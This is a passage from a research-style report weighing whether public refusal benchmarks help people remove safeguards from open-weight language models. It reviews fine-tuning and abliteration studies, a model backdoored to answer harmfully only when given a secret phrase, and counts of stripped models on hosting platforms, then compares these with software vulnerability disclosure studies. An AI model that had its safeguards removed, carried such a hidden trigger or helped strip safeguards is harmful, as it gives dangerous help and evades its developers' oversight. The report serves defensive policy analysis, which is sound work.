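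An attacker could detect such damage with a public judge that grades usefulness, but also with any public exam on harmless subjects, as the results from Guo's team show. Keeping the judge secret would take away a convenient check without hiding the damage. Removing safeguards also doesn't always cause noticeable damage. Qi and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned models could still produce high-quality harmful answers and even did slightly better on some harmless tasks.

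How much real help a stripped model gives is harder to establish. Dombrowski's team estimated it with a simple product:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Accuracy comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from the 1,111 openly harmful questions. The largest Llama model scored about 85% on the biology multiple-choice questions. A model with that accuracy would have a capability score of about 0.04 if it complied with 5% of harmful questions, and 0.81 if it complied with 95%. A small model with 55% accuracy would score only 0.52 at 95% compliance, so removing the safeguards from a more knowledgeable model releases more dangerous capability.

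Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product could be too high if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. A direct test would compare the model's answers to realistic harmful questions with expert-written answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could pose significant security risks. They released their own harmful questions without answers. FAR.AI adds in its summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, that the small datasets used may not fully reveal how helpful or dangerous a model is.

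### What defenders gained from public tests

The same experiments also show how public benchmarks help people trying to make models safer. Asif and Amiri designed a fine-tuning method that avoids disturbing the parts of a model's internal state linked to refusal, and used public test sets to compare it with ordinary fine-tuning and two earlier defences. After Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, attack success was at least 69% with ordinary fine-tuning, between 10% and 27% with the earlier defences, and no more than 2% with the new method. With harmless training data, the new method kept the rate at 7% or below in both models they tested. It lowered accuracy on the task the model was learning by two to four percentage points, and by more when the training examples were harmful.

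This protects a business that wants its customized model to stay safe, but it doesn't stop an attacker with an open-weight model, who can choose another way to fine-tune it. The remedy that Guo and colleagues tested has the same limit. Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. An honest developer can use a public benchmark to find the problem and then fix it with a small amount of extra data.

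Defenders have also used public requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used jailbroken models' answers to AdvBench requests to locate parameters that support harmful answers. They then disabled these parameters, at most about 0.001% of the total, and tested the models on requests from a different set. The models gave far less harmful help under every jailbreak tested, even when the researchers also prevented them from refusing, and kept most of their other abilities. Disabling parameters found from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer appear to depend on some of the same parameters.

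Further training on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give harmful answers, and Orgad and colleagues present their work as a source of insight rather than a ready defence. However, some retrained models copied the form of a harmful answer without any usable substance, and a judge that checked only for refusals would have counted those answers as successes. A defence along these lines might leave attackers with models that comply but can't help much, and researchers would need a judge that assesses the substance of answers to tell whether it had worked.

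Testing models after safeguard removal can also change which safety training looks best. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open-weight models before and after removal, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Six were versions of one small model that differed in the safety measures used in their initial training, such as filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, labelling it, and adding examples of refusal. Before removal, the version with only filtering and rewriting refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but it complied with many of them afterward. The version with all four measures still refused most harmful prompts after removal and changed least.

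This is promising evidence for safety measures that begin early in training, but it comes from small models, one kind of safeguard removal and only 50 harmful prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile measure, although none of the six versions isolates it. The comparison also depended on the developers releasing intermediate versions of their model, which matters as much here as the choice of prompts.

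FAR.AI hopes its toolkit will encourage stronger safeguards for open-weight models, just as standard attacks helped researchers make image-recognition systems more robust. The toolkit uses StrongREJECT's public judge to decide whether a model has complied, so its developers didn't have to build and check their own. They wrote new questions, though, because they found that AdvBench and StrongREJECT dealt mostly with ordinary crime. Defenders, like attackers, can therefore write their own requests if no list is available, but defenders also need a shared list to compare results.

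Qi and colleagues initially withheld their 330 requests and the models' answers because they thought releasing them could make harmful behaviour easier to find and use. To let others repeat the experiment, they also reported results on AdvBench, whose requests they considered less practical for criminals. Others could check the work from the start only because AdvBench was already public. Researchers including Guo's team and Orgad's have since used the 330 requests under the name HEx-PHI.

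Qi's team also suggested testing every fine-tuned model before release, then built one that could pass such a test. It gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of the plain requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they came with a secret phrase. Keeping the benchmark's requests secret wouldn't have exposed this, because the model had learned to refuse harmful requests in general when they lacked the phrase.

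### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared the same removal effort with and without a published benchmark. Some used public requests and others used requests created for the study, but they also differed in their models, techniques and judges, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of publication. They also didn't test whether access to a good judge lets people remove safeguards faster or with less damage.

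A suitable experiment would give three groups of people the same model, computing budget and deadline. One group would write its own requests, another would receive a benchmark's requests, and the third would receive the benchmark's requests and its judge. The researchers would score every altered model on a hidden test set and grade how useful its answers were. Comparing the groups would give separate estimates of what the requests and the judge add.

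The benchmark would have to be new, because the first group could already have copies of AdvBench or HarmBench. Participants should also vary in skill, because most of the benefit may go to people with intermediate skill, and this might not show up in an average across all participants.

Such an experiment needn't involve harmful knowledge. Researchers could borrow Nikolić and colleagues' idea and train a model to refuse mathematics questions, then give some groups a published list of such questions and keep another list hidden. They could check every answer exactly, and if a model leaked after its refusals were removed, the removal would only have restored its willingness to do mathematics. The main weakness is that these refusals might be unrealistically easy to remove, because developers may instil refusal of harmful requests more deeply than researchers can instil refusal of mathematics.

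Detecting small effects would also require many attempts. Suppose researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They would need about 60 independent attempts in each group if a benchmark raised the chance of successful removal from 10% to 30%, but about 13,500 if it raised the chance from 90% to 91%. AI agents could make many of those attempts, though they might not need the same help as people. Researchers could also record the time taken and the quality of the resulting model, which would reveal a benefit even if every group eventually succeeded.

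## Field data on stripped models

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from the stripped models people have already shared. If a shortage of harmful requests had been holding producers back, they should have shared many more models once benchmarks made those requests easy to get. The clearest jump in the data came in November 2025, when an automated removal tool appeared, more than two years after AdvBench became public.

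### How 10a Labs counted stripped models

10a Labs searched one large hosting platform for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific producers had published. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant, which left 12,360 repositories, online folders that usually hold one model or dataset.

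Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models, whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed. Another 8,164 were repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on an ordinary computer. The rest were 547 blends of stripped models with other models and the 178 datasets that 10a Labs classed as malicious.

The people who produce stripped models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and other people turned a single producer's 192 originals into about 1,800 copies. Deleting an original does little to make it unavailable because copies remain, and one producer's success can supply many users, as assumed in the calculation for independent producers.

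The team also searched a public code-sharing site and found 1,643 applications that run on stripped models or recommend them. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

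Nobody checked the model classifications by hand, so their error rate is unknown. 10a Labs also acknowledges that it missed private models and models on other platforms, and that several repositories can hold the same model. The totals are approximate, but comparisons over time are more reliable if the errors stayed roughly constant.

### What changed in late 2025

Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the automated tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Removing safeguards had previously required a working knowledge of a model's internals, but the tool automated most of the process.

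The timing strongly suggests that the tool caused much of the increase. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. People who used the tool were also more likely to make more than one model. Only 48.7% of them stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

The supply of harmful requests did not increase comparably that November. AdvBench had been available throughout the period, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT for all but its first weeks. Published requests alone can't have determined how quickly people produced stripped models, or the increase would have come much sooner. Many would-be producers seem to have lacked the skill or time to use the requests, and the tool reduced the need for both.

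The tool may not explain the whole increase. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. If its share was similar throughout the four and a half months, other methods still produced about 155 models a month, well above the earlier average of 89. The tool may have made some of these too, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of the technique used. Output may also have been growing already, which a 22-month average would hide. Because 10a Labs could find only models that were still online, deletions probably lowered its count for 2024 more than for 2026.

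The data contain no months without AdvBench, which is a more basic problem. They show what happened when someone introduced a tool while requests were already public, but they can't show what would happen if those requests disappeared. The tool may itself rely on public requests, either to alter a model or to check the result. Public requests might even have become more useful to attackers once people without expertise could use them.

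Still, a toolmaker needs only one list of harmful requests, and a home-made one would probably have been enough, since other experiments removed safeguards with between ten and 100 harmful examples. Once someone has built a benchmark's requests into a tool, withdrawing the benchmark would not affect the tool's users.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled a longer series in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tracing models without safeguards back to March 2022. They found that monthly output, including compressed copies, began to grow in April 2023 and rose from 42 models that month to 872 in March 2025. The growth started about three months before AdvBench appeared in July 2023.

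Stripping continued after the benchmark's release, but that is weak evidence that the benchmark had an effect. Meta released Llama 2 in the same month as the benchmark, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) links surges in stripped models to the release of popular open-weight models such as Llama 2. The data can't separate the benchmark's effect from the effect of having a better model to strip.

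Applications followed a different timetable from models. According to 10a Labs, developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the removal tool existed, as a service that simplifies installing models matured. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentions that service. This suggests that the difficulty of installing models limited use more than the supply of stripped models did, and a refusal benchmark doesn't help someone who only wants to install an existing model.

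### Why the counts differ

Three research teams searched the same hosting platform and published very different totals.

| Study | Period covered | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including compressed copies and some models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found by keyword, including copies |
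| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Models altered on purpose, with copies counted separately |

Copies account for much of the difference between the two studies' counts. About 75% of the models Lin and colleagues counted are compressed versions of others, which leaves roughly 2,950. That is much closer to 10a Labs' number of originals than the headline figures are to each other, although the studies cover different periods.

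The teams also used different definitions. Lin and colleagues looked for models without proper safeguards, whether or not those safeguards had been removed. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is an original Mistral release that never had moderation mechanisms. It counts as a model that will answer harmful requests, but not as a case of safeguard removal.

The researchers' search method probably found some models that a keyword search would miss. They mapped how 17,104 models and the associated datasets descended from one another, then trained a classifier to spread known labels across this network. For example, a model trained on a dataset full of harmful answers would probably be labeled "uncensored" even if its description didn't use the word. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on models with known labels, but those labels came from the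 models' descriptions, so this accuracy partly measures agreement with what developers wrote.

Sokhansanj identified models by keywords, including some for role-play, so the count may include models built for fiction whose safeguards nobody had altered. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the platform listed more than 6,000 models stripped with one popular technique in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. All these sources put the number of stripped models in the thousands, but comparing one team's total with another's would not give a growth rate.

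### How readily stripped models comply

A model labeled as stripped may still refuse harmful requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests, counting partial as well as full compliance. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance varied a good deal within each group. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, and the most compliant modified model answered nearly all of them. Model size made no consistent difference.

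The journal *Future Internet* published a correction in January 2026 that adds text and a reference to the article's background section. The correction's abstract mentions no change to the results. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% from the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, but the published article's 80.0% is the one to use.

Lin and colleagues found a similar contrast with 55 requests from another public test. On average, 84 models labelled uncensored answered 69.3% of the requests, while 22 labelled censored answered 23.1%. The team counted any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count as help. But the contrast also appeared when two language models rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, with the uncensored models averaging above 4 and the censored ones below 2.

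Sokhansanj's check on his judge suggests that attackers may now have less need for a public judge built for the purpose. He labelled 300 answers himself and had five language models label them using the same written instructions. GPT-5 agreed with his compliance labels 99.7% of the time. OpenAI's larger open-weight model, which anyone can run privately, agreed 94.3% of the time, but an older Llama model agreed only 68.3% of the time. Someone with a capable general model and a page of instructions can therefore measure compliance fairly well. Judging whether an answer about weapons would work remains much harder, and a public judge that could do this would help attackers more.

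The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests refusals, gives a more extreme result from a smaller sample of stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* announced the benchmark's pilot in 2026. The organisation, which wants safety tests of this kind to be published, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 types of terrorist misuse, and each was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up. In some the user stated a harmful purpose, in others a benign one such as research, and in the rest no purpose.

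The pilot included two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and around a third gave help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Changing only the stated purpose from harmful to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, though a person with a stripped model has little need for such a pretext.

Two models are too few to represent thousands, and with an average of about 92 answers per model, a score of 100% doesn't rule out an occasional refusal. But the organisation had built its own test, so the requests were probably new to whoever stripped these models. The result therefore fits the experiments in which safeguard removal carried over to requests that weren't used in the removal.

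In 15% of cases in the pilot, a model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content anyway. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would probably record many of these answers as refusals, so a seller who relied on such a judge could report a refusal rate that was too high.

### Refusal rates as a selling point

The commercial service that advertised a refusal rate of 2.2% had paid an established producer to make the model. According to 10a Labs, other people then published 73 repackaged copies, and 77 applications use either the model or the service. The company evidently expected a low refusal rate to attract customers. The advertisement is good evidence that people treat a low score as a goal, but it doesn't show whether the producer used the score while altering the model or only measured it afterwards.

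Customers also can't tell from the percentage alone which test produced it or how reliable it is. A refusal rate of 2.2% could come from one refusal in 45 requests or from seven in StrongREJECT's 313. The true rate could be as high as 12% in the first case and about 5% in the second.

A military example shows more clearly how a refusal rate becomes an optimization target. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the company EdgeRunner AI argue that soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, so a model should not decline their legitimate questions. They built three benchmarks for military tasks that count each refusal as an error, which makes zero the best score. They ran the benchmarks on 31 public models, then stripped a military model to test whether stripping alone would solve the refusal problem.

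The company describes its benchmarks as the first known ones for military tasks, so it had to write its own requests. It released one of the three sets, which others can now use to pursue the same score for any purpose.

### Why people remove safeguards

People make and use stripped models for various reasons, some of them respectable. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that because they are tools, some people will use them for crime. He objected that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which he said "creates a stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

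Other people have practical reasons for using models without safeguards. The head of an AI security company told NPR that these models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A terrorism researcher said that police might use them to simulate possible attacks. A defender testing a company's network may well need the same kinds of answers as an attacker, and a model can't distinguish the two by the wording of a request alone.

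NPR also reported that a user in a chat room sympathetic to the Islamic State group claimed to have researched explosives for an attack with an "uncensored" model. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was recommended the automated removal tool. NPR describes the evidence of how people use these models as anecdotal, because the models run on people's own computers, where the original developers can't see what anyone asks them.

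Developers' descriptions show more broadly what they intend their models for, but not how people use them. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models in their study for stated functions, and a model could have more than one. They found 5,056 that offered uncensored content in general and 3,446 for erotic or other adult role-play. Far fewer mentioned offensive cybersecurity (413) or medical advice and anatomy (390). Most requests in a benchmark about weapons or malware would be of little use to someone making a model for erotic fiction.

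Estimates of malicious intent depend heavily on how it is defined. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 applications from the same code-sharing site as 10a Labs. They judged most to be benign and only 14 (6%) to be malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs' figure of 25% comes from a larger, later sample and includes applications for hacking and fraud, so the difference doesn't show that malicious intent became more common.

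A producer's motive for removing a model's safeguards also matters less once the model is public. A security researcher who keeps a stripped model on a private machine adds little risk, but if the researcher posts it online, people with other purposes can download it.

### What the field data leave out

None of these studies records which test sets producers used to strip models or check the results, so they can't show how many stripped models were made or checked using a public benchmark. Sokhansanj sensibly left AdvBench out of his tests because producers might have trained on it, but his precaution isn't evidence that they did.

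Lin and colleagues come closest, because they recorded training data where developers disclosed it. Developers listed datasets for only 637 models. They named 719 different datasets, and the most common was a collection of conversations used for 87 models. The team also identified 398 datasets with harmful content. Of those it could trace, 55 were written by language models, 28 were copied from websites, and 28 were combinations or parts of earlier datasets. Producers clearly have sources other than benchmarks, but a combined dataset could still contain a benchmark's requests.

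Researchers could check this by searching the 719 listed datasets, and the 178 that 10a Labs found, for exact copies and paraphrases of requests in the main public benchmarks. This would show whether producers trained on the benchmarks, but not whether they used them to score models, since running a benchmark need not leave a trace in the training data. To detect scoring, researchers would have to examine the requests and scoring rules supplied with removal tools, read the test results that producers publish, and ask producers how they decide that a model is finished. They could start with the most productive accounts, since 22 accounts made 31% of the originals.

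A team might also find evidence in the models themselves by testing a large sample on AdvBench and on newly written requests matched for subject and difficulty. If stripped models complied noticeably more often with the AdvBench requests, and unmodified models showed no such gap, producers had probably tuned on those requests or close copies. Finding no gap would be much weaker evidence that they had not, because removal carries over so well to new requests that a model stripped with AdvBench might score the same on both.

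Sokhansanj's results by category give one weak clue about whether producers work from public lists. After modification, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% on requests for harmful instructions, such as those for fraud, but it rose least on requests that invited prejudice. Producers could have worked from public lists dominated by ordinary crime, or most of them could have had no interest in making a model bigoted, which is the explanation Sokhansanj leans towards. Comparing models whose producers disclosed their training requests with models whose producers wrote their own would help decide between these explanations.

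## Software security studies of attacks after disclosure

Evidence on the effects of publication is better for ordinary software, where researchers have studied attacks after disclosure for about two decades. They have dated records of when a flaw became public, when a patch appeared and when attacks began. In these studies, the early release of working attack code is linked to earlier attacks, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The results also suggest that publicity speeds up defence, but that benefit depends on patches, which the owner of a copy of a model can refuse to install.

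### What the studies measure

An exploit is a program, or a set of instructions, that takes advantage of a flaw. A zero-day attack uses a flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly. Most of the studies identify flaws by their entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue. The studies report measures that sound alike but quantify different things.

| Measure | What it counts |
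|---|---|
| Attack frequency | Attempts to use a flaw against one computer per day, successful or not |
| Time to exploitation | Days from a flaw's publication to the first known attack |
| Exploit availability | Share of flaws for which someone publishes exploit code within a set period |
| Time to remediate | Days an organisation takes to fix a flaw on its own computers |
| Life expectancy | Time from a flaw's private discovery until the public learns of it |
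| Rediscovery rate | Chance that someone else finds a privately known flaw within a set period |

The average time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation can be negative. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 60 days before its publication, another on the day of publication, and three others 2, 5 and 30 days after. The average is −4.6 days, although only one of the five attacks came before publication. The median, 2 days, describes the typical case better. Neither figure includes flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority.

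VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines*, which covers 2023 to 2026, measures the time from a flaw's publication in a national database to its addition to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. The company groups flaws by the year it listed them, so a flaw published in 2019 and first listed in 2026 adds a gap of about seven years to the 2026 results. A delay in noticing an attack lengthens the gap further. VulnCheck calculates the share of flaws it listed on or before the day of publication, and the number of days after publication by which it had listed half and three quarters of the flaws. A few extreme cases distort these figures less than they would an average.

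### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots to record attacks. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to identify. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, they classed each flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

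The team first compared how each group's average number of attacks changed from one period to the next. By this comparison, publishing a secret flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published flaw removed 0.48. Both figures appear to depend on a sign error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the paper's table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign cuts the effect of publishing to about 0.25 and the effect of patching to almost nothing. The remaining 0.25 comes from a single drop in average attacks on secret flaws, from 2.38 to 0.11, and the 2.38 has a standard error of 2.22.

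Arora and colleagues preferred a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time. In that regression, publishing is associated with 0.11 more attacks per computer per day and patching with a further 0.17, so patching now appears to increase attacks. A third model, which accounts for time since publication and for the many flaws with no attacks, estimates that patching removes about 31 attacks a day. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the data, because published flaws drew an average of 0.45 attacks a day, including those with no attacks.

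Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, which probably explains why the estimates vary so much. Publishing a flaw increases attacks according to all three methods, but their estimates of the size of the increase are unreliable, and their results for patches conflict. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of damage.

The team's timing figures suggest that a patch can help attackers act sooner. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after when a patch was released with the announcement. Attackers can study a patch to see what it changes, and may still be able to exploit the flaw because many users install the patch late.

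### Attacks on real computers

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied records of programs downloaded to 11 million real computers running security software from Symantec, which employed them both. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws already public by the time of the study, then searched the records for each file's first appearance. If a file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they counted a zero-day attack.

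They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days on average. Secrecy did not stop these attacks, but it kept most of them small, since 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines before disclosure.

Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after a flaw was disclosed, but this range probably overstates the effect of disclosure. They counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards, and antivirus companies write new detection rules once they know about a flaw. Part of the increase could therefore reflect better detection or the change of data source.

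The timing of disclosure isn't random either. An attack that spreads is more likely to attract attention, so growth in attacks can cause disclosure as well as follow it. Attackers who expect a flaw to become public may also hurry to use it. In the two weeks before the disclosure of a flaw used against the security company RSA in 2011, attackers sent the exploit file to 15 organisations. Every flaw in the sample already had a working exploit, so the increase after disclosure reflects the spread of existing attacks and can't show how often publication gives attackers an idea they would not otherwise have had.

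In their data on flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, 42% of those that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure appeared in attacks within 30 days. Some attackers evidently follow announcements closely, although this figure again leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

### Full and limited disclosure

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened if the discoverer had told only the vendor. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) comes closer by comparing flaws that discoverers announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported privately. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) explains that such a system issues an alert when network traffic matches the pattern of an attack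 on a known flaw. An alert therefore doesn't mean the attack succeeded.

Attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms with full disclosure than with limited disclosure. They also stopped sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham interpret the earlier end as a sign that firms had adopted countermeasures faster, making attacks less worthwhile. They conclude that their results show a trade-off and don't establish that limited disclosure is better.

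Their interpretation is plausible, but attackers could also have moved on because they had already reached most of the targets they wanted. Alerts record attempts, not outcomes, so they can't show which explanation is right. If the total number of attacks is the same, full disclosure does less harm only if firms stop more of them, and firms are less likely to be prepared for early attacks.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws. They suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention.

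### When exploit code comes before the patch

Publishing a program that exploits a flaw is a separate decision from announcing the flaw, and it is rare. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164. About 4.1% of flaws had such code within a year of publication. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, but some took far longer, which raised the mean to 91 days.

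In 2021, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, from the security research firm Cyentia, tested whether releasing exploit code before a patch helps or hurts defenders. Cyentia and its partner Kenna Security combined records from nearly 500 organisations with data on attacks, for flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53 for others, although people who favour early release argue that it prompts faster repairs. Rules for detecting the attacks also arrived later.

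Some of the ten-day difference may be unavoidable, because if the time is measured from disclosure, it includes the wait for the vendor to write the patch. The figures therefore suggest that early release doesn't make organisations act fast enough to compensate, but they don't show that it makes them slower.

Cyentia found that, on average across several hundred organisations, repairs stayed ahead of attacks for most of the period if the patch came out before the exploit code. Most of that lead disappeared if the exploit code came out first.

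Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code also had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Of all the flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% showed signs of attack, and 1.3% had both, so attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without. Attackers often manage without public code, since about two thirds of the exploited flaws had none.

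By contrast, an earlier volume in the series, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction v6*, reports that attackers exploited 473 of more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019, and that over half of the 473 already had exploit code by the time they entered the CVE list. The two volumes cover different years and may count exploit code differently. Either way, public code is available to many attackers but unnecessary for many others.

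### Why timing alone does not prove cause

Researchers and attackers may choose the same flaws, so the gap between 20% and 2.6% does not by itself show that published code causes attacks. A flaw in a popular program is worth more to an attacker and brings more attention to a researcher who demonstrates it.

An invented example shows how much this could explain. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws, of which 1,000 are in popular software. Attackers ignore published code and exploit 30% of the popular group and 1% of the rest. Researchers publish code for 500 flaws in the popular group and 150 of the others. Attackers then exploit about 23% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without. This gap is close to the one in Cyentia's data, even though publication has no effect in the example.

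The real effect is unlikely to be zero, since public code saves attackers work, but the example shows that we can't infer its size from the raw gap. The 98-day figure has the same problem, because an early attack can lead to early exploit code. Researchers sometimes publish code before a patch because attackers are already using the flaw and defenders need to understand it.

Comparing full with limited disclosure still leaves some of the difficulty, because discoverers choose which method to use. Someone might announce a flaw at once because it is easy to find or because the vendor is known for ignoring reports. In either case, attacks could come sooner even if the announcement had no effect.

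The order of events also varies too much for a simple timeline to isolate the cause of later attacks. Cyentia found that only 16% of the 473 exploited flaws followed the most common sequence, and that several milestones tend to fall close to publication. When an announcement, a patch and exploit code all appear in the same week, any of them could cause a later rise in attacks.

Settling whether disclosure affects attacks would require choosing at random which flaws to publish, or when. Short of that, the most convincing evidence is a consistent pattern across studies with different weaknesses. In data from honeypots, antivirus records, intrusion alerts and Cyentia, disclosure or exploit code is associated with earlier or more frequent attacks. That makes some causal effect likely, but it doesn't justify using 15 or 100,000 as a multiplier for the harm from publication.

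### What vendors and users do with the information

The main argument for publicity is that it pressures vendors. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in a 2010 journal article, using records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and issues public warnings. Arora and colleagues summarise a 2005 version, which found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC disclosed. CERT/CC's reputation may have mattered as well as the publicity, so an unknown researcher who posts a flaw online might get a slower response.

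Many users don't install available patches. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracked server software at more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations between 2000 and 2018. It found that 57% used software with severe security flaws even when secure versions were available. Some firms did not install an update even after news that it fixed a severe flaw, and the cost of updating affected how firms responded.

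The speed of repair also varies widely between products. According to Cyentia, organisations fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but take roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP products. Over the 24 months compared, repairs stayed ahead of attacks the whole time for Google and Microsoft, but for only three months for Siemens and WordPress. The same disclosure policy can therefore favour defenders of one product and attackers of another, depending mostly on how updates reach users.

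### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Secrecy protects people only while nobody else finds the flaw. Ozment measured rediscovery over months, using flaws reported to Microsoft. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, covered a much longer period, using records of more than 200 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times, the public still didn't know about roughly 40% of them.

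The privately held flaws that RAND studied, and their exploits, had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a summary of the research, puts the chance that someone else finds and discloses a given flaw at about 5.7% a year. The 6.9 years is how long the flaws stayed out of public view, while the 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras reported is how long attacks ran before disclosure, so the two figures don't conflict.

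At a constant 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery within *t* years is

$$1-(1-0.057)^t$$

This gives 44% after ten years. Reaching the 80% threshold in Rescorla's example would take about 27 years, longer than most software stays in use. The chance that someone else will find such a flaw is a weak reason to publish it.

The rate may not apply to other flaws, however. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a Lawfare article, describes the data as a small and possibly unusual collection. It also points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about a rival who finds a flaw and says nothing. Such a rival wouldn't appear in the data. But there may be more people who publish flaws than capable spies looking for them, in which case RAND's rate would overestimate secret rediscovery.

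### What AI-written exploits change

The attack data in these studies are mostly from 2020 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all exploits. Federal Times reports that the median time to develop a working exploit in RAND's data was 22 days. AI models can now do much of this work. The faster they do it, the less an attacker gains from published exploit code, because a description of the flaw or a copy of the patch may be enough to write an exploit.

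Holding back exploit code would then delay attackers less than the 98-day figure suggests. Announcements and patches would be riskier to release, because an attacker could turn them into exploits before most users had updated. Organisations that need 900 days to fix half their flaws would be the most exposed.

Rediscovery should also become more common if many people search the same software with similar models, so a rate of 5.7% a year is probably too low for flaws that AI can find. Vendors can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. The net effect depends on whether users also receive and install patches faster.

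The lesson for AI benchmarks is that publication can make less difference as attackers' alternatives improve. A modern language model can write harmful requests even more easily than exploit code, so a public list of such requests saves an attacker less work now than AdvBench did in 2023.

### Jailbreak artifacts compared with exploit code

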